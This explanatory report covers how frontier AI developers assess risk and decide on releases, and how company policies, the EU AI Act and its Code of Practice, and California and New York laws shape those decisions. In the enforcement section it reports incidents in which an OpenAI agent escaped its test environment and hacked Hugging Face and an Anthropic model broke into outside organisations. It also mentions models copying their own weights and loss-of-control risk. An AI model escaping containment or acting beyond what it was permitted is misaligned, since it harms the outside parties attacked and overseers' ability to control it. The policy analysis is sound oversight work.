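# Risk assessment and release decisions for frontier AI models

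## What a risk assessment is for

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Anthropic's language model Claude 2 was one in September 2023 but would not count as one today. Before companies train, use or release such a model, they do a risk assessment, in which they try to work out what harm the model could do, how severe and how likely that harm would be, and whether they can accept the risk. The companies do most of this work themselves, under policies they wrote and now partly under EU and Californian rules. They rely on it for decisions at every stage, from starting a training run to publishing the finished model for anyone to copy.

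### The basic terms

Suppose a model can coach a person with no scientific training through making a biological weapon. That ability is a hazard, or a source of possible harm. The harm is the illness and death that would follow if someone used the weapon. Severity is the size of the harm. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) reserved the word "catastrophic" for damage on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens within a stated period. The period matters because a chance of one in a thousand per year grows to about one in a hundred over a decade.

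Risk combines severity and likelihood. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the two for each harmful event and add up the results:

risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of 10,000 deaths and a one-in-ten yearly chance of 100 deaths both come to ten expected deaths a year. Few people would treat these two risks as the same, which is a good reason to report severity and likelihood side by side. Standard guidance allows this, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

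A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering what users send it, limiting who gets access, or guarding the computers that store it. Residual risk is what remains once the safeguards are in place. Marginal risk is what the model adds to the risk that would exist without it. For example, suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 10 in 10,000 without the model, 50 in 10,000 if the company releases the model unprotected, and 20 in 10,000 if it releases the model with safeguards. The protected release then has a residual risk of 20 in 10,000 and a marginal risk of 10 in 10,000.

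Measuring marginal risk helps a company avoid withholding a model that only repeats what textbooks already offer, which would sacrifice the model's benefits without preventing any harm. But the result depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a rival has already released an unprotected model of equal ability, and the chance of an attack is now 50 in 10,000, five times what it was before either model existed. The company's own release barely raises that chance, so its marginal risk is near zero. If every company reasons this way, the total risk can rise without the increase appearing in any single assessment. Ziosi and colleagues found developers using a mixture of baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic measured risk against a world of search engines and textbooks and excluded other companies' language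 models from the baseline.

### The decisions at stake

A model can do damage before anyone outside the company touches it. Anthropic's policy therefore separated deployment risks, which come from people using a model, from containment risks, which come from merely having one, because somebody might steal it or it might escape control during internal use. An assessment can inform at least six decisions:

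- Starting or continuing a training run. In December 2023 OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, planned tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.
- Internal use, by the company's own staff and systems. The most advanced models often go into service here first, and outsiders know far less about how companies make this decision than about public launches.
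- Limited access, for testers or selected customers whom the company can vet.
- General release through an app or an API, a connection through which other firms' software sends requests to the model. The model stays on servers that the developer controls.
- Publishing the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it.
- Withdrawal of a model that turns out to be more dangerous than the company had judged.

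Unlike other kinds of release, publishing a model's weights is irreversible. A developer that hosts its own model can tighten the filters, close an account or switch the model off. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot reach the copies on other people's machines, and taking down the official download does not remove them. These copies also lack the filters and monitoring that ran on the developer's servers. They keep the refusal training, but as Holden Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), anyone who holds the weights can reverse it, even if no prompt could have overcome it in the original model. Theft has much the same effect as publication, which is why the security of the weights is so prominent in company policies.

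Developers cannot correct a model once they publish its weights, so an assessment before publication has to cover what others may later add through further training or new tools. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the leading closed models by less than a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. If that gap holds, keeping weights private will keep a dangerous ability out of downloadable models for no more than about a year, unless the developers who reach it next also decide not to publish.

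### From assessment to decision

A risk assessment's most basic purpose is to inform the decision to develop or release a model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued for this in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. People who disagree widely about how dangerous AI is can support the same rule if it stops development when tests find dangerous abilities and lets it continue when they don't. METR acknowledged that this works only if the tests are accurate, and that the science behind them was very new.

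Assessments also help a company choose its safeguards. OpenAI's 2023 framework called for two scores for each model. Testers would score versions without safeguards, including some deliberately trained for misuse, to determine how tightly the company guarded the weights. They would then score the protected model to determine whether the company could release it. Using separate scores makes sense because a thief could run the model without the filters that ordinary customers encounter. Early assessment also gives a company time to prepare. In *Dario Amodei’s prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*, Amodei (2023) said that Anthropic, which he runs, had to greatly expand its security and testing teams to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of protections before it had models that needed them.

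A risk assessment should also leave a record that outsiders can check, but practice has lagged. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards. Several of the companies require senior staff to review the results, but they rarely explain what information the reviewers consider or how they compare it with the thresholds. A reader can therefore learn that a company found the risk acceptable but can't tell whether it was right.

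The company first identifies the ways a model could cause harm, estimates how severe and how likely each one is, and compares the estimates with a threshold it set beforehand. Where an estimate exceeds the threshold, the company adds safeguards and assesses the risk that remains. If this residual risk is still too high, it adds more safeguards, narrows the release or stops. If the residual risk is acceptable, it goes ahead and records its reasons. It reassesses when the model, its tools, its users or the world around it change, and may have to withdraw what it released.

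*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) relates three quantities: how much risk is tolerable, how capable the model is, and how well the safeguards work. Any two determine the third, so a company that knows its risk tolerance and its model's capability can derive the protection it needs. According to the paper, developers in practice have few safeguards against the worst risks and cannot improve them at will, so they can really vary only how capable a model they build. When they cannot achieve the required protection, this reasoning suggests a pause.

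### How it compares with risk management elsewhere

This sequence is familiar in aviation and medical devices. Under ISO 31000, the general risk-management standard of the International Organization for Standardization, an organisation sets its scope and criteria, identifies risks, analyses them, evaluates them against the criteria and treats the ones it cannot accept. It monitors, consults and keeps records throughout. In the standard, "risk evaluation" means the comparison with the criteria, whereas an AI company's "evaluation" is usually a test of the model, which is part of the analysis. ISO 31000 also defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. Frontier AI policies are closer to safety standards such as ISO 14971 for medical devices, where risk means the probability and severity of harm.

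Risk assessment methods from other industries fit frontier AI poorly in several ways, beginning with the lack of data. The US Federal Aviation Administration limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Engineers can work towards such a number because they have long records of how parts fail. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics or of models escaping control, so assessors rely on tests of what models can do and on expert judgement.

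Safety standards also start from a product's intended use and its foreseeable misuse. These are easier to define for a ventilator, which is used on patients in a hospital ward, than for a frontier model, which may debug software for one user and discuss chemistry with the next. Other firms retrain the model and build it into products its developer never sees. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

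Frontier models also change many times in the five years between ISO's reviews of a standard. Amodei said in 2023 that people can predict that models will improve in general, but not which particular skills they will gain, including dangerous ones. He compared this to a new model of car that might turn out to have a rocket boost.

Companies have responded mostly by setting thresholds for model capabilities as a stand-in for the risk itself. Campos and colleagues object that companies generally ignore the risk-management literature in their policies and depart from its norms without explaining why, most importantly by never stating how much risk they will tolerate. This last objection is the strongest. Scarce accident data makes it hard to measure the chance of a disaster, but a company can state what chance it would accept without that data. General standards could also borrow from the companies.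 In their 2025 comparison, Ziosi and colleagues credit the companies with methods that general standards lack, such as early tests that need few resources and trigger a deeper assessment when a model shows warning signs.

### Where "if this capability, then these safeguards" came from

Anthropic published the first of these policies on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the underlying idea. The policy defined AI Safety Levels, modeled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Amodei described each level as an if-then rule under which the company will not release a model that shows certain dangerous abilities, or train more powerful ones, until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2. Level 3 would begin when access to a model substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or when the model showed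 early signs of being able to copy itself and operate alone. For level 3 models, the company promised security strong enough to make theft by criminals unlikely, and no release until expert attackers had tried and failed to get the model to help with catastrophic misuse. It did not define level 4 but promised to do so before training a level 3 model.

ARC Evals set out the general scheme a week later and raised the objection that the policies could make matters worse if only careful companies slowed down. It therefore proposed an escape clause. A company that judged its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous, and had exhausted other remedies, might in some scenarios continue, provided it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. This disclosure offers little protection unless a government then acts, and ARC Evals itself wrote that voluntary commitments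 would not be enough to contain the risks.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework followed on 18 December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and the model's ability to act on its own. A model that helped experts make a known weapon rated medium. One that let someone with an introductory biology course make it rated high. OpenAI would release only models that rated medium or below with safeguards in place, and would continue developing only those that rated high or below.

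At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024, governments secured voluntary commitments from sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and China's Zhipu.ai. The UK government published them as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. The companies would develop or deploy a model further only if they assessed that the residual risk stayed below those thresholds, and not at all if no safeguard could keep it there. Each company set its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*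 (2024).

Not all of the original sixteen companies delivered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey from December 2025, lists twelve companies with published policies, ten of them from the original group. The six missing are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Nine of the twelve policies include conditions for halting a release, and eight include conditions for halting development. The policy from Cohere, which had signed in Seoul, includes neither.

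## What EU law requires before release

Companies faced no penalty for breaking the Seoul commitments, but some of the same promises are now law in the European Union. The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, gained the power to enforce those rules on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the rules began to apply have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

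A developer doesn't need EU approval before releasing a model. It assesses the model, decides by its own criteria whether the risk is acceptable, and sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office can object, but the developer doesn't have to wait for its answer.

### Which models count

The strictest rules cover general-purpose models "with systemic risk", whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and which could therefore cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because abilities are hard to measure, under Article 51 of the Act a model is presumed to belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations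 per parameter for each piece of text the model learns from. A model with 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of training text would need 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold.

A provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a model on the market, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the 10²⁵ threshold for computing power, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite the computing power, but the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its size, training data and number of users. The Commission says in its published answers to common questions that a model's autonomy or use of tools can also be decisive. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law.

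Under Article 55, providers of these models must test them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests in which people try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware that stores it.

The Act has separate pre-market rules for high-risk AI systems, which are finished products for sensitive uses such as policing, border control and hiring. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model must meet these rules, while the model's developer is responsible for systemic risk. Before selling the tool, the company must set up risk management, record-keeping, data checks and human oversight, register the tool in an EU database and write instructions for its users. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports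 that the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Enforcement against providers of general-purpose models still began on schedule.

### The framework and the risk analysis

Article 55 does not specify how to carry out an assessment. Most of the detail is in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote the chapter as independent experts appointed by the Commission. Companies can choose whether to sign the code.

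A signatory starts with a safety framework, which must contain its criteria for acceptable risk, the safeguards it will need at each level of capability, and the points in a model's life at which it will run quick tests. The company must also estimate when one of its models will exceed the highest level any of them has reached so far. This forecast should make the company less likely to reach a dangerous capability before its protections are ready, which was Amodei's worry about Anthropic in 2023. The company reviews the framework at least every 12 months after release, and sooner if an incident or a change in how it builds models casts doubt on it.

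The company then identifies the model's risks. Every signatory has to assess four of them:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

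The provider must also look for other risks, including threats to infrastructure, threats to privacy and concentration of power. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. Ziosi and colleagues found that most organisations don't do this systematically for misuse.

The company starts the analysis with information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records, expert interviews and the abilities of competing products. It then tests the model itself, including with open-ended tests meant to reveal abilities nobody was looking for. It maps the steps that lead from the model to the harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may express the estimate as a range of percentages and a range of damage in euros, but it may also use a label such as "moderate", so it can complete the process without giving a number for the chance of a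 catastrophe.

Signatories to the Code must go through the full process at least once before a model goes on the market. Lighter duties apply to a model that is no more dangerous than an earlier "safe reference model". To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor differences that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. The reference model will usually have gone through the full process. But a model that was on the market before the Code was published can also serve, even if it was never assessed to the Code's standard, as long as the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

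### Deciding whether the risk is acceptable

Commitment 4 of the Code makes release depend on the assessment. Its two measures cover the criteria (Measure 4.1) and what the company does with the result (Measure 4.2).

Under Measure 4.1, the company defines capability thresholds, called "systemic risk tiers", for each risk. It must describe them by what a model can do, and it can add other measures, such as how the model tends to behave or an estimate of the risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. For risks outside the four that every company assesses, the company can use a different kind of criterion if tiers don't suit the risk.

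The company must then explain how it uses the criteria to judge each risk and the overall risk, and justify why a model that meets them is acceptable. The overall risk matters because several risks that each fall just short of the limit could together be more than the company should accept.

When it applies the criteria, the company has to leave a safety margin for improvements in the model after the assessment, errors in the assessment and the possibility that safeguards fail. Suppose a company's tier for cyberattacks begins at the point where a model completes 60% of a set of simulated break-ins, and its new model completes 52%. With earlier models, customers who wrote better prompts and added tools raised the score by about ten points within months. The same gain could take the new model to about 62%, so the company should have the safeguards for that tier in place before release, even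 though the model didn't reach the tier in testing. The Code gives no figure for the margin. Samwald and colleagues ask only that it be appropriate to the risk and take these uncertainties into account.

Under Measure 4.2, the company may proceed only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as putting it on the market, so as written it applies to training runs and internal use too. If the risks are unacceptable, or the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must hold the model back, restrict access, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. Before going further, it must also add safeguards and repeat the risk identification, the analysis and the decision. If the risks are still unacceptable, the company must repeat the process, and the Code doesn't limit how many times it can do so.

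The company sets every threshold in this procedure. Neither the Act nor the Code states a maximum acceptable probability of a mass-casualty attack or any other harm. A signatory must estimate likelihood and severity and take the estimates into account, but it can define its tiers purely by capability and never set a limit on the risk. The Code therefore does not resolve Campos and colleagues' complaint that companies never say how much risk they will tolerate. Two companies with identical models and test results could set different thresholds and reach opposite decisions. A company whose model exceeds its highest tier can also add a higher one, though it must justify the change, record it in a changelog and show it to the AI Office.

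A marginal-risk clause lets a company accept more risk from its model because comparable models are already available. After a meeting with the Code's signatories, the AI Office issued a report on 3 August 2026 that allowed such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict requirements for evidence and procedure, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Each company still decides how much risk to accept before applying such a clause.

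### Safeguards and the Model Report

The Code also lets a company choose its safeguards, and suggests options such as filtering training data, monitoring requests and giving vetted users access first. The safeguards must withstand attempts to get around them, including by retraining the model, and must suit the way the company releases it.

The minimum standard for security is more concrete. Signatories must protect a model against outside groups with the skills of about ten experienced professionals, several months to work and a budget of up to €1 million. They must also guard against insiders, including an AI model trying to copy its own weights out of storage. The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download, since a thief would gain little from it.

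The company sets out its case in a Safety and Security Model Report. There, the company explains in detail why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are and what would make its argument fail. It also describes how it decided to go ahead, and whether governments, outside evaluators or anyone else influenced the decision. The report includes the relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. The samples let the AI Office see what the model did as well as how it scored.

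| Document | Deadline under the Act or the Code |
|---|---|
| Notice that a model meets the compute threshold | Within two weeks of meeting it, or of learning that the model will |
| Safety framework | Final within four weeks of that notice, and at least two weeks before release; to the AI Office within five business days of becoming final |
| Model Report | To the AI Office by the day of release, or up to 15 business days later if the Office accepts that the company is acting in good faith and has an interim report |
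| Updated Model Report | To the AI Office within five business days of becoming final; at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions |

If a company uses all the time it has, the AI Office might see the framework only a week before release and the full Model Report three weeks after release, though the interim report contains the company's reasons for going ahead. This timetable is weakest when a company publishes a model's weights, because nobody can reverse that release and a late objection can do little about it. A late objection can still change how a company runs a model on its own servers.

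The public sees less than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish a summary of its framework and Model Report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it can remove commercially sensitive details. In July 2026, OpenAI described how its safety work corresponds to the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). Readers can learn the company's procedures from such a description, but they would need the Model Report to judge whether the company was right about a particular model.

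### What signing means

The Code is voluntary, and providers can show that they comply with the Act by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Signing gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the AI Office can still find the argument unconvincing. The Code itself states that following it is not conclusive evidence that a provider has met its legal duties. Lawyers sometimes overstate the legal effect of signing. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, for example, says signatories receive a "presumption of compliance".

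Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta announced on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code was published, that it would not sign. Article 55 of the AI Act still binds Meta, which must find its own way to show that it assesses and reduces systemic risk. According to UGGC Avocats, the Commission has said it will apply stricter checks to companies that don't sign.

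### What the AI Office can do about a weak assessment

The AI Office usually starts by formally requesting documents and information. If the answers are insufficient, it can test the model itself. It can then require the provider to correct a breach or add safeguards, and in serious cases it can restrict the model in the EU or have it withdrawn or recalled. The Commission can also evaluate models before release, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). However, a provider is free to launch unless the Commission intervenes.

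Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fines cover breaches of the Act's duties, misleading answers, refusal to let the AI Office test a model and failure to carry out an order, but not breaches of the Code as such. To fine a company for setting its risk tiers too high, the Commission would have to show that the company's assessment or safeguards fell short of Article 55, which sets no threshold to compare them with. The Code helps a little, because it requires signatories to put their justification in writing, and the AI Office can test the model to check it.

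### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Some requests concerned copyright and training data. In others, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, independent testing and monitoring after release (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*).

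In October the AI Office followed up on two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had broken into three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said it had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies. That was still the position on 6 December, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI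 and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

Any such case will have to settle whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) points out that nobody knows how these rules apply to a model that breaks out of a closed test and affects real systems. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI has said that the model chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model that it never released. That could give the company a defence if Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market.

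The Commission has given two different accounts of when the rules apply. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and reduce risks from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But a Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said it would not apply the rules during testing unless the model escaped and affected the EU market. On the first account, a company can break the law by running a dangerous test without a proper assessment, even if nothing goes wrong. On the second, the AI Office cannot act until the model has escaped and affected the EU market, which the assessment should have prevented. Signatories of the Code have promised to assess their models during development in any case, but the Commission can fine them only for breaking the Act.

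### Companies still grade themselves

The Code requires much that company policies lacked. A signatory must now write down the reasoning behind its decision, allow for errors in its own tests, and give the results to a regulator that can test the model. In The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier calls the rules "fully fit for purpose" and says they have already made companies hand over information. He declined to give details, so outsiders cannot tell whether the information changed any company's decision.

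Critics reply that the company still judges its own model. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a provider can say it has fixed a problem, or that it has shut down one model and moved to another. He wants regulators to check whether signatories keep their promises in the Code, and to spell out what safeguards regulators could demand, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the provider solves the problem. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, considers information requests a necessary first step but not enough to enforce the Act.

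The critics are right about the formal position, since the company writes the criteria, runs most of the tests and makes the decision. How much this matters depends on whether the AI Office is willing to say that a company's criteria are too weak. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October that the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A company could do well on all three and still set its limit for acceptable risk too high.

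The AI Office also needs staff and access to test a model itself. It has about 125 staff, which both Pandit and Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, consider too few. By May 2026, before its powers began, the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times about the company's Mythos model without getting access, while the UK's AI Security Institute had already tested it, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The EU eventually tested Mythos, but US export control orders delayed the testing for months, and an EU official told The New Indian Express that this could happen again. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on what providers tell it, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

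## What US law requires, and what is proposed

No US law in force requires a company to show that a frontier model is safe before releasing it. California requires the largest developers to assess catastrophic risk by their own methods, publish a summary when they release a model, and follow the policy they published. New York will require much the same from 1 January 2027. The federal government tests some models before release, but only if the developers agree. Of the three main bills before Congress in December 2026, one would require approval before every release, and all three would let the government block a dangerous model.

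### California's SB 53

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. The full text is in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Act covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including any further training by the same developer. This threshold is ten times the EU's.

Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Smaller developers of frontier models have a few duties, such as publishing basic facts about a model, but the Act's penalty clause applies only to large developers.

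The Act defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
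- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

These numbers describe severity only. The Act gives no figure for likelihood, so one company could treat a yearly chance of one in 10,000 as material while another ignored it. The severity limit is much lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but it applies to single incidents. If a model stole $5 billion through thousands of unconnected small frauds, each fraud would fall far below the $1 billion limit.

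The definition also excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A company can discount information its model provides if a textbook contains it, but not if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. For this kind of harm, companies therefore cannot use each other's releases to justify their own.

A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework, which the Act calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside testing, the security of unreleased weights and risks from internal use. One of the ten is how the company reviews its assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model. The Act doesn't specify any result that should stop a release.

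The company must also publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report summarises the company's catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside evaluators' involvement and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. A system card, the document that developers usually publish with a model, can serve as this report. The company can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe and justify the cuts where it safely can. This gives the public more information than the EU's Code guarantees, but much less than the AI Office receives in the full Model Report.

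The Act comes closest to controlling releases by making companies liable for breaking their own frameworks. If a company promises not to release a model with advanced hacking skills until outside experts have tried to defeat its safeguards, and then skips that test, California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, even if the model harms nobody. Skipping the test would not be a violation if the company had promised only that it "may" consult outside experts, so the Act gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises.

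A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. As written, the law lets a company relax one of its own rules, release a model under the new rule and explain the change a few weeks later, although the transparency report might reveal it sooner.

The penalties are small. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of revenue, while the EU could fine it up to €15 million. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company followed its framework. The Act's whistleblower protections help by letting employees who assess or manage these risks report violations to the attorney general and by forbidding the company to retaliate.

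### New York's RAISE Act

New York came closer to making release depend on the risk itself. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025 (S. 6953-B), barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would still have assessed the risk, but a court could have held that it had accepted too much. The weakness of such a rule is that it sets no numerical threshold for "unreasonable" either, so a developer might learn what the word meant only after a release.

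Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 but negotiated changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Hochul and legislative leaders used California's law as their model, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment repealed the original article, including the ban. The replacement text, published by the New York State Senate, matches California's law almost word for word in its definitions of a frontier model, a large developer and catastrophic risk, and in the report it requires at release.

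New York added requirements of its own. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, paid for by the developers, will administer the law and can write further rules on reporting and publication.

From 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement with this office before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement is the law's only formal precondition for release, and it covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, not how dangerous the model is. Operating without one can cost $1,000 a day.

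A pending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law*, would restore part of what the amendment removed. It would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by 1 July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". Companies would then have to meet standards they hadn't written, though these would apply to their frameworks and not directly to each model.

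### How OpenAI turned the duties into a document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as both the company's framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. It covers the four risks that every signatory of the Code must assess, and takes its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion in damage from the Californian law. For most of these risks, it sets out three tiers of capability. For example, a model reaches the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021. Because that baseline is fixed, a rival's new model can't make OpenAI's own look less dangerous.

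Unlike SB 53 itself, the document makes release depend on the assessment. If the residual risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has added enough safeguards. If the risk is acceptable, the company writes down why and the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. When OpenAI can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, it may treat the model as if it has, and it says it has done so in the past.

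This promise should be enforceable in California, because SB 53 penalises a company that breaks its own framework. But OpenAI never says how much risk is acceptable, and it decides whether a model has reached a tier by what it calls a "holistic judgment". The attorney general could more easily prove that OpenAI skipped a step, such as writing the justification, than that it judged the risk wrongly. OpenAI also says only that it "may" seek outside experts' views. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and thinks monitoring after release may address that risk better than testing beforehand.

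OpenAI kept its Preparedness Framework, which dates from 2023, alongside the new document. In its announcement on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond the law. The framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on a legal compute threshold.

OpenAI designated only the newer of its two documents as its framework under SB 53, so it could argue in court that breaking a promise found only in the older one, the Preparedness Framework, carries no penalty. The attorney general could reply that the newer document describes the two as working together and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of deployment decisions. Either way, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them.

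### Federal review before release

The federal government has been testing AI models under agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic reached agreements in 2024 with the body now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the government. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to submit new models before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*.

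The White House considered going further in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an early draft of an executive order would have made review mandatory, and that a later draft called for 90 days of access. The order President Trump signed on 2 June provides for up to 30 days of voluntary access before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. It also states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

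The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and code-breaking, makes the final decision on which models the order covers. It relies on a classified benchmark of hacking ability, so developers have no published threshold to check their models against, and the order might not cover a model that is dangerous only in biology.

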